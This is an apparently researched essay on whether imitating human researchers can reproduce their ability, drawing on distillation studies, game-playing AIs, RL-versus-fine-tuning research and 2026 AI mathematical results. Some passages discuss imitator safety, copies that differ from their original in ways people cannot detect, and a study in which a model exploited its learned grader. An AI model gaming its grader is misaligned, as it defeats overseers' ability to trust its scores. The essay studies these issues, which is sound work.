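A copy can pick up a stronger thinker's style without the ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT answers that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, and more training data did not help. One copy answered a question about reinforcement learning in ChatGPT's usual format, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

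Starting from a larger model and narrowing the goal each helped much more than adding examples. Training only on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question greatly improved accuracy on questions of that kind.

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) found that models imitated a scholar better when they had access to that scholar's papers than when they had someone else's. But student raters judged at least 89% of the outputs to be either simple imitation of the scholar's past research or a failed attempt at the scholar's way of thinking. If the underlying model can't do a scholar's kind of work, a few million tokens of their papers will probably teach it their tone and favorite topics but not the ability to do that work, and readers outside the field may not notice what is missing.

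Later work has made the 2023 result look less general. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, most of which included long reasoning before the answer. One 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% after DeepSeek trained it directly with RL. So imitation can transfer real ability when the demonstrations include the reasoning and the starting model is strong enough to use it.

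R1 had learned its reasoning from reward, and it wrote far more of it than any person could. But the comparison still supports recording Bob while he works instead of relying on his papers, which resemble ChatGPT's finished answers more than R1's reasoning. It also suggests that copies of a person could improve a great deal as the underlying models improve, even without new data about that person.

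### Does a useful copy have to be exact?

Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that exact imitation is generally harder than superior skill. His example was Shusaku, a 19th-century Japanese Go master. He thought a program that could beat Shusaku would be easier to build than one whose play a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An exact imitator needs all of its target's abilities in addition to its own. Eli, a commenter, explained that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone but few, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them.

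This argument is persuasive about exact copies, but good research doesn't require an exact copy. The share of Bob's choices that a copy matches is a poor measure of its value. If there are three equally good next steps and Bob takes one, a copy that picks among them at random will match him only a third of the time, but its choices will be just as good. A copy could also match him on 95% of steps and still be of little use, if the other 5% were the unusual decisions that made his work exceptional.

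Small losses can also compound. In Shockley's model, where a researcher's output is the product of eight abilities, a copy that was 10% worse than Bob at each would produce about 43% as much (0.9⁸). That loss would be large for a person, but tolerable if the copy ran much faster than Bob.

For safety, the kind of difference between a copy and the original matters more than its size. In criticizing a plan by Christiano, Yudkowsky said that a copy of Christiano would still be fairly safe if it were only slightly less intelligent and known to differ in no other way. But a copy that merely passed for human in conversation could differ in any way that people can't detect. Tests like the one with Dennett measure only this weaker kind of resemblance. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible and said that his approach did not depend on it. He hoped to catch harmful differences by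 having a more capable system inspect the weaker one, though making that inspection work would be a separate problem.

### Would a copy keep learning?

Even a very good copy of Bob would reproduce him only as he was when the recording ended. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued that this makes imitators much less capable than the people they copy. He was replying to Cole Wyeth, whose plan for safe AI relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe. Byrnes accepted that imitation can capture what a person does today, but doubted that it can capture how a person works out something new over weeks and months. A language model's weights don't change when it discovers something. It can still use what is in its prompt, but Byrnes considered that a poor substitute for updating the weights.

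Wyeth answered that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. He agreed that current methods are not faithful enough for this, but expected that solving continual learning for other AI systems would also make it possible for imitators.

Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Developers would stop its training at a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. They would then train an ordinary network on the whole history of AlphaZero's improvement up to that rating, and ask the network to continue improving to 3500 without playing any practice games or changing its weights. Byrnes was sure it would fail, and Wyeth agreed. But Wyeth thought a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero does. Gwern Branwen argued that a language model could write out a search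 through possible moves as text, and then learn from the improved judgments. Looking at 14 moves and 14 replies to each, for example, takes about 200 board positions, which fit in a long prompt. Byrnes did not object, but pointed out that such a system updates its weights as it goes, which he had said would be necessary.

The disagreement then moved to what drives those updates. If a score drives them, the system is no longer a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies. In Byrnes's example, a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it then trains on the game's score. Wyeth wanted a system that learns only by imitation, including imitation of how people learn. He also suspected that occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning might be enough, but that would not be pure imitation, and nothing would stop the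 model from learning its own mistakes.

Experiments support part of Wyeth's view. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to imitate records of RL systems gradually learning simple tasks, such as finding a hidden goal in a dark room. On new tasks of the same kind, the network improved by trial and error without changes to its weights, and needed fewer attempts than the systems it had copied. So imitation can teach a model a way of learning. But the new tasks were small, closely related to the training tasks, and had a clear signal of success.

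Models can also learn a good deal from a long prompt. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and translated example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Later research on other models found that nearly all of this benefit came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. A researcher entering a new area often has few examples and has to rely on reasoning.

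There is much less evidence for learning over months. Commercial AI agents extend their memory on long tasks by writing notes and reading them later, but training on reward has shaped how they do this, so their success doesn't show what a pure imitator could do. Notes also preserve errors, and Sinha and colleagues found that errors can lead to further errors. To learn how Bob learns, a model would probably need dated records of how his understanding changed over several projects, including the ideas he gave up, and few researchers have kept such records.

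Byrnes is probably right about copies made with current methods when a project requires months of building new understanding. For projects that take a few days, or that stay within an area Bob already knows well, a copy that keeps notes might lose little by being fixed. Developers could also update the copy with new recordings of Bob. But if it ran at 100 times his speed, it would do a year of work in less than four days, and Bob would have recorded almost nothing new by then.

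## How strong have imitators become at games?

Nobody has a good way to measure how much of a researcher's ability an imitator reproduces, but such measurements are routine in games. Players have ratings, websites store millions of games by people at every level, and developers can test the same system after imitation and again after training on reward. The clearest comparisons date from 2016 to 2022, so the systems are old. In most of them, imitation alone produced a system that played well but was much weaker than the best people in the data, and adding search or training on reward brought it up to their level.

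On the Elo scale, which chess and Go both use, a player with a 200-point advantage can expect to score about 76%, and one with a 400-point advantage about 91%. Ratings from different games or different websites are not comparable.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how it was built. The first step was to train a network to predict moves in 160,000 online games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top amateur grades. The network chose the same move as the human player in 57% of new positions, compared with 44% for the best earlier work.

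When the network simply played the moves it predicted, it was rated 1517. On the same scale, a program that had reached 2 dan online was rated 1298, and two that had reached 6 dan were rated about 1900. So the imitator was probably a 3 or 4 dan player, weaker than the people it had learned from.

Silver and colleagues then had the network play against earlier versions of itself for a day, with winning as the only reward. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games, a gain of at least 240 Elo points.

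Search helped much more. AlphaGo plays on from promising moves and counts which ones lead to wins. A version that searched using only networks trained on human moves had a rating of 2416. Adding a network trained on self-play games to judge positions raised this to 2890, close to the 2908 of Fan Hui, the European champion. About 900 of the 1,400 points gained over plain imitation therefore came without reward training, although adding the parts in another order would change the split. Search is a borderline case of imitation, like choosing among many outputs, because it scores the system's own candidate moves.

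The imitation network also guided the search better than the stronger network trained on reward. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. An imitator may therefore be more useful for suggesting ideas than its strength indicates, if something else can test them.

Among AlphaGo's imitation networks, those that predicted people's moves better also played better. One that predicted 55.9% of moves won 67% of its games against one that predicted 55.4%. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself, did not fit this pattern. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it a year later in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* and, for comparison, trained a network of the same design on human games. The network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves,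 while AlphaGo Zero's predicted only 49.0%. But when both networks used search, AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of starting to train.

The human-trained network had learned people's habits along with their skill, and a move that differs from a professional's isn't necessarily worse. AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard corner sequences on its own and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn "ladders", a simple way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

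After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same method but also learned from human games and used hand-designed inputs. Google DeepMind (2017) explained AlphaGo Zero's strength by its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. The result fits this explanation, but the hand-designed inputs may also have affected Master's play, so we can't tell from the match how much the human games held it back.

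### StarCraft II

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. To build AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained networks on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22% (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised one network's win rate from 87% to 96% against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which Google DeepMind (2019) rates at about the level of a human gold-league player.

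In anonymous games on the official server, the imitators had an average rating of 3,699, which is better than 84% of players. That rating is close to the bottom of the range in the original data and about 2,500 points below the players whose wins they had imitated last. Under the game's rating formula, a player rated 3,699 would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against an opponent rated 6,200. Selecting the best demonstrations did not give the imitators the ability of the people who produced them.

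Vinyals and colleagues then trained the networks for 44 days by RL against a large group of other AI players. AlphaStar's final ratings were between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players.

The imitators were probably not as strong as imitation could have made them. They were trained mainly to give RL a varied set of strategies to start from, and 16,000 games is a small sample of top play. But better imitation seems unlikely to have closed most of a 2,500-point gap.

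StarCraft also shows how much reward training can depend on imitation. In shorter runs on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues changed how the system used human games and rated the results on a separate scale:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1400 |
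| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1540 |

In StarCraft, RL from scratch did much worse than imitation, and RL that started from the imitator but wasn't kept close to it improved very little. There are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a strategy such as building aircraft helps only after a long series of correct steps. Random exploration almost never completes such a series, so the system gets almost no reward to learn from. Longer training might have helped, as it did in Go, but research seems more like StarCraft, because random steps rarely produce useful results.

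### Planning close to the imitator

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who form and break alliances. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. A system that learns only by playing against itself may develop habits that human players don't understand, which makes it hard to cooperate with.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined an imitator with planning. Their program looks for moves that lead to good results but pays a penalty for departing from what the imitator would do. If τ is the imitator's behavior and π is the program's, it maximizes

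expected score − λ D(π‖τ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the size of the penalty. For a single decision with known scores u, the best solution gives each action a a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

Suppose the imitator gives a popular move a probability of 70% and an unusual one 5%, and planning estimates that the popular move has a 40% chance of winning and the unusual one 70%. With λ = 1, the popular move is about ten times as likely to be chosen as the unusual one. With λ = 0.1, the unusual move is 1.4 times as likely as the popular one. Planning can therefore make a good but unusual move more likely, whereas a low temperature would make it less likely. But planning can never pick a move that has zero probability under the imitator.

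In Diplomacy, combining imitation with search predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and played substantially better. In chess and Go, it beat pure imitation at both prediction and play. So the imitators were missing something that human players do, and looking ahead supplied some of it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that imitators had played worse than the people they copied in all three games. Its programs were also trained by RL, with the same kind of penalty for departing from human play, and they came first and third by rating in a tournament with 62 human players.

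### Chess at the highest ratings

Models trained to imitate weak chess players can outplay everyone in their training data when sampled at a low temperature, which removes random mistakes. This helps less when the models imitate strong players, who make fewer such mistakes, so matching the best players is a harder test.

The best evidence comes from Allie, the model of human players that takes their ratings as an input. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of it play on Lichess, along with the older Maia models. The table gives each system's performance level against people rated about 2500, who are in the top 0.4% of players on the site.

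| System | Performance |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version trained on the closest rating | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling its moves | 2136 |
| Allie, set to a rating of 2500 and playing its most probable move | 2260 |
| Allie with the same amount of search in every position | 2318 |
| Allie with more search where people would think longer | 2528 |

Without search, even the best version of Allie fell about 240 points short, and it lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rating labels, a low temperature and separate models for each level may not be enough to match strong players. With about 50 simulated continuations per move, Allie caught up. It had learned to judge positions by predicting the results of human games, so no part of it came from reward training or a chess engine.

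This is the strongest play by a human-imitating system in any of these studies, but it is still well below the best people. Top professionals are rated about 3000 on the scale Zhang and colleagues use, and a player at 2528 would score only about 6% against them. Lichess ratings also tend to be higher than official ones, so the paper's description, "grandmaster level", is probably generous. The games were also fast, with a few minutes per player. Slower games contain better moves, but far fewer slow games are available online.

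Newer models predict people's moves better. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues describe Maia-3, which correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search. The improvement is largest for very strong play, at up to 5 percentage points over earlier models without search. Monroe and colleagues argue that weak players are hard to predict because they are inconsistent, and that no model can do much about this. Strong players are more consistent but have more sophisticated reasons for their moves, so a better model can learn more from them. Increasing the model's size helped several times as much with strong play as with weak play.

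This is encouraging for imitating experts, because it suggests that some apparent limits of imitation are really limits of the model. But it doesn't show that Maia-3 plays as well as the people it predicts. The published results for Maia-3 measure only its predictions, and AlphaGo Zero showed that better prediction doesn't always mean stronger play.

Examples of the very best play are scarce even in chess. Only 205 of the 884,049 positions in the standard test set for these models come from games rated above 2850. Monroe and colleagues balanced their training data by rating, but put everyone above 2600 in one group. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, trained a small model on 117 million games. The model also takes account of recent moves and the time left on the clock, and it predicts 55.2% of moves. However, it puts all players rated 2000 or higher in a single group, so it cannot be set to play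 like a world champion. A simpler method in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) was least accurate at predicting the moves of novices and experts.

Search can make an imitator better or worse at predicting human moves, depending on the players' level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, found that search made Maia worse at predicting the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900. Search improved Allie's predictions for players rated about 2300 and above. A likely explanation is that strong players calculate further ahead.

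### Grandmaster-level chess without search

One well-known result seems to contradict this. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against human players without any search during play. Their paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, was earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

However, the network learned from a chess engine's evaluations rather than from human moves. Ruoss and colleagues took only the positions from 10 million human games. They had Stockfish, an engine that uses search and is far stronger than any person, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The network was trained to predict these estimates, a method called distillation, and it plays the move with the highest one.

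Even so, Allie was probably not held back by the size of its network, which is slightly larger than that of the system trained on Stockfish's estimates. Both systems played fast games on Lichess without search, but the one that learned from Stockfish was rated about 600 points above Allie's best performance. A human game shows only one move per position, which may be a mistake, whereas Stockfish's estimates rank all the alternatives. Leading researchers rarely leave anything comparable, such as an assessment of every experiment they could have run.

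Networks trained on games by Leela, an engine that learned from self-play, also play well without search. Monroe and colleagues built one that outplayed the network of Ruoss and colleagues by 75 to 167 points, depending on how it chose its moves. To copy this approach for research, a developer would first need a system that was already better than the best researchers.

### Does AlphaStar predict what research will need?

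In a 2024 online discussion about safer ways to train AI, one participant expected imitation to remain the most efficient way to gain new abilities until AI was very close to human level. Another pointed out that AlphaStar had needed a massive amount of reinforcement learning to get close to the best human players. The second participant did not consider this a huge amount of evidence and thought experience with language models was probably more informative. But AlphaStar had performed a long task about as well as top professionals, which language models at the time arguably had not done in any field.

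The first participant replied that AlphaStar was specialized, that StarCraft has an easy reward signal, and that AlphaStar had far less human data to imitate, especially from related activities. A language model can apply what it learns from textbooks, code and arguments to a research problem, while AlphaStar had only recordings of StarCraft. Even AlphaStar started from imitation. The other participant agreed that most of the learning could come from imitation even when a system gets a lot of RL, and guessed that RL on code at the time helped about as much as two to three times more computing power would.

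The point about related data is the best of these replies, and it has a little support from chess. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted 53.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the Maia models. But GPT-3.5 was about two thousand times as large and may have seen a lot of chess in its training data, so this is weak evidence that knowledge from other subjects helped.

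StarCraft's easy reward signal explains why RL worked so well there, and it is a reason to expect less from RL in research. It doesn't explain why the imitators stopped at a rating of 3,699, because imitation doesn't use the signal. The fact that AlphaStar started from imitation is also compatible with both views. RL did badly without the basic skills and strategies that imitation supplied, but it was RL that took AlphaStar from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%. If research is similar, imitation could produce competent researchers and still fall short of the best.

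### How research differs from games

Games and research both require long series of decisions, and a record of chess moves omits the thinking behind them, just as a paper does. Researchers can record their reasoning as they work, but Allie had no records of players' reasoning to learn from and needed search as a substitute.

Search is much harder in research. A chess program has the exact rules and can try thousands of continuations in seconds, while a real experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs and some programming come closest to a game. Conceptual alignment research has nothing like a final score that a search could use to compare lines of argument.

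Games also differ from research in the data available for imitation. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie was limited mainly by the number of human games available, even with 91 million of them, and that doubling the model's size made little difference. Those games also all had the same rules and goal, whereas researchers often have to decide what the goal should be, an ability that game results don't measure.

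On the other hand, inconsistency does more harm in games than in research. One terrible move can lose an otherwise excellent game, and Allie's opponents complained about its late-game blunders. In research, one good idea can make up for a hundred failures if somebody recognizes it and discards the rest. An imitator that only sometimes works at an expert's level would have a poor chess rating but might still be valuable in a field where people can easily check its results.

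## Does the research ability of current models come from imitation or from reward?

AlphaStar's developers measured its strength after imitation and again after RL. People outside the AI companies can't do the same for the models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, so they have to rely on what companies publish about training and on experiments with smaller models.

### How a frontier model is made

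DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 is one of the fullest public accounts of how a reasoning model was trained. DeepSeek trained R1 in five stages and later used its answers to train smaller models.

| Stage | What the model learned from | Where that came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14.8 trillion tokens of text | Mostly people |
| First fine-tuning | Thousands of long worked solutions | AI models, with editing by people |
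| First RL stage | Scores for its own answers in mathematics, programming and logic | Mostly programs that check answers |
| Second fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples | Mostly AI models, including R1 after its first RL stage |
| Second RL stage | Scores for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness | Programs, and models of people's preferences |

Only pretraining is mainly imitation of people. Both fine-tuning stages also train the model to imitate examples, but most of those examples came from AI, and many came from a model that had already learned from reward.

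Other companies have described a similar order in less detail. OpenAI has said since 2024 that it uses RL to teach its reasoning models to think. Anthropic has written that it pretrains its models, then trains them on feedback from people and other AI models. Even pretraining is becoming less purely an imitation of people, since AI models wrote almost half of the text used for K2-Horizon.

### Famous problems solved in 2026

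On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. It gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

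Alpöge, who had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, guided much of the work. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then got well ahead of him, partly because the proof needed an area of mathematics that he had not mastered. For example, Claude suggested dealing with primes up to X by using a chain of about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

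Anthropic has also described an attempt with much less guidance. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself while he mostly sent encouragement. This produced a new lower bound, which is an advance but not a proof. The difference suggests that Alpöge's direction mattered a lot, though the two attempts may have used different versions of Claude.

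People contributed less to two results in theoretical computer science. The first is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, said that the exponent could never be lower than some fixed fraction of n. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that refute it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's version as a multiple of

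n × log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, though only for enormous formulas.

*A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens to do so, more than five times the text of 300 research papers. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

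The second result, VP ≠ VNP, settles a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. Anthropic released a proof on November 23 that no similarly fast method exists for the permanent, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. In Anthropic's version, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n table grows at least as fast as 2 raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), which is faster than any power of n.

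An internal Claude model found this proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day"). Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, adds that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

Complexity theorists had long pursued a program to attack the problem with algebraic geometry, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none, so the model did not simply finish a project that people had nearly completed. The proof splits the problem into two cases and handles one by diagonalization, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls "the oldest trick in the book". At least part of the achievement, then, was finding a new use for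 known techniques.

Models available to the public can do similar work. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm settled a question that had been open for decades. The three researchers write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas, and they checked and simplified the argument.

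These results and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September show that models can do research at the highest level, at least in mathematics, but not that imitation alone could produce such models. Anthropic's statement about the 3-SAT algorithm gives the date and the number of tokens but not the training method, and the companies' usual methods include a lot of RL. The successes are also concentrated in subjects where a program can check a proof, which is where RL works best. This fits the view that reward contributed a lot, but a checker also helps a model discard bad ideas while it works, however its developers trained it.

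### Does RL teach anything new?

Some researchers think that RL mostly makes a model use abilities it already has. They often test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 54%. But the base model catches up at about 18 attempts, and with 64 it would solve about 96% of the problems, while the RL-trained model would still solve only 60%.

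In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the RL-trained versions wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more efficient at finding solutions the base models could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger model extended that range.

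*Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with rewards handed out at random. The model's score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were for correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model already had. But they did little for models from other families, and later work suggested that Qwen models had seen some of the test problems in pretraining.

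A model can also get a high pass@k by guessing. The answers in the American high-school competition that many of these studies use are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, an RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent competition problems even with many attempts. But Yue and colleagues had read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain all of the high pass@k scores.

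Longer and more varied RL may also give a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many kinds of logic puzzle. The trained model almost always solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, extra training sometimes made it less likely to solve a problem within many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had learned from R1's answers, so it was not trained purely by imitating people.

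*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) tested more directly for new skills. A model first learned a set of invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time, and then learned by RL to apply two in a row. It also became much better at applying three or four in a row, which it had never practiced. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-step problems produced almost no such improvement.

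These findings are easier to reconcile if RL can extend what a model knows but can't start from nothing. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch on artificial problems, so exactly what they had seen was known. RL increased success over 128 attempts when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when they were easy or far too hard. The models could transfer a skill to a new kind of setting only if they had seen at least a little of that setting in pretraining.

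The argument about pass@k may matter less for research than it seems to. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps in a row. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts, while an RL-trained model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it in about 13% of attempts. By the strictest definition, RL has added no new ability, because the base model could already take every step, but in practice only the RL-trained model would finish the proof. Going back to correct mistakes, as researchers do, would help both models, but a model also has to learn when to do that.

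### Learning from solutions and learning from scores

DeepSeek tested what reward adds by making R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 with no fine-tuning on solutions. RL raised the base model's score on the 2024 high-school competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. So the model did not need anybody to demonstrate long reasoning to do well on these problems. However, the base model had already read a vast amount of mathematics, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that its web data included many answers written by other companies' models.

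In 2023, Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared fine-tuning a model on human solutions with fine-tuning it on its own. They had the model write many solutions to mathematical and programming problems, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. This simple form of reward optimization worked considerably better than fine-tuning on human solutions. It still worked better when they used only one of the model's solutions per problem. Human solutions often skip steps that a model needs to write down, as in the earlier example of an expert who sees at once that a proof will work.

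Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to combine four playing cards to make 24, then tested it under different rules. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Further fine-tuning on correct answers lowered the success rate under the new rules from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. The model needed some fine-tuning before RL would work, because otherwise it didn't give its answers in a usable form.

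This contrast may be due more to the demonstrations than to imitation itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that fine-tuning could match or beat RL on similar games when the instructions varied and the demonstrations included worked reasoning. DeepSeek likewise found that a model learned more from R1's solutions than from RL. Imitation can apparently be very effective when it has good records of reasoning to learn from, but R1 learned to produce such records through reward.

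### Who wrote the thousand examples?

Several well-known results suggest that a model needs only about a thousand good demonstrations. If this were true of research, the scarcity of elite work would hardly matter.

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA. Most of the examples came from online forums, and the researchers wrote some themselves. People judged LIMA's answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. Nearly all of the examples came from people, but they taught the model to answer everyday questions clearly, using knowledge it already had.

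In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model called s1 by fine-tuning an existing model on 1,000 hard questions with worked solutions. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a competition, while s1 solved 15, or 17 when it was made to think for longer. The worked solutions came from a Google reasoning model, and the original model had also been through RL, so reward had shaped both the solutions and the model trained on them.

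*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) tested whether human-written solutions could replace AI-written reasoning. Just 20 long solutions from a reasoning model were enough to make a 32-billion-parameter base model outperform a specialized mathematical model more than twice as large. Solutions written by people, and edited over several rounds to be more like the AI's, also helped but did not work as well.

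This is evidence against pure imitation, though it comes from one group and a small number of examples. People may find it unnatural to write out every doubt and failed attempt, and those who did so here were solving set problems, not recording their ordinary work. Recordings of researchers thinking aloud might suit a model better. The 20 examples were too few to teach the model much mathematics, so they mostly showed it how to use what it already knew. It had learned this in pretraining, but not entirely from human text. The model belongs to the Qwen 2.5 family, whose developers say they trained it on mathematical text written by earlier Qwen models, including one trained with RL. Most of the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues came from the same family, so they were not pure imitators of people either.

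### Reward from a few expert judgments

RL is harder to use for conceptual research because no program can check the answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to address this with a limited number of expert judgments. One of their tasks was to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment in an alignment project. They used about 360 real project proposals and trained Claude Haiku 4.5.

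A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the expert and wrote a detailed assessment and a score for each plan it received. Ye and Benton trained a second copy of Haiku to imitate these assessments, and this copy then graded the many plans that RL requires. A model in training tends to find plans that such a grader scores highly but that are no better, so Ye and Benton regularly collected new assessments of the latest plans and retrained the grader.

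Having the expert score every plan raised the average by 18 points and took on the order of 100,000 judgments. The imitation grader achieved the full gain with about a tenth as many. In the other task, writing short stories, graders that learned only from the expert's scores were much easier to fool than those that also learned from its written reasons. Giving the grader written rules instead of training it saved more of the expert's time but recovered only about 35% of the gain on the alignment task. Training against an unmodified copy of Haiku did about as well if stopped at the right moment.

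If a human expert spent half an hour on each plan, 10,000 judgments would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Ten experts could do this in a few months, which is realistic for a large company. Ye and Benton did not carry out any of the plans, so their result shows that a weak model can learn to write plans that a stronger model grades highly, but not whether it would learn to do better research. Much of the safety argument for imitation also does not apply to this method, because the grader imitates an expert's judgments but the model that writes the plans learns to get high grades. Ye and Benton had to keep correcting the grader because the model learned to exploit it.

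### Sutskever's doubts about generalization

In 2023, Sutskever expected a model that predicted ordinary people's text well to far surpass those people. By 2025, he was more worried about how little models gain from their training. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem.

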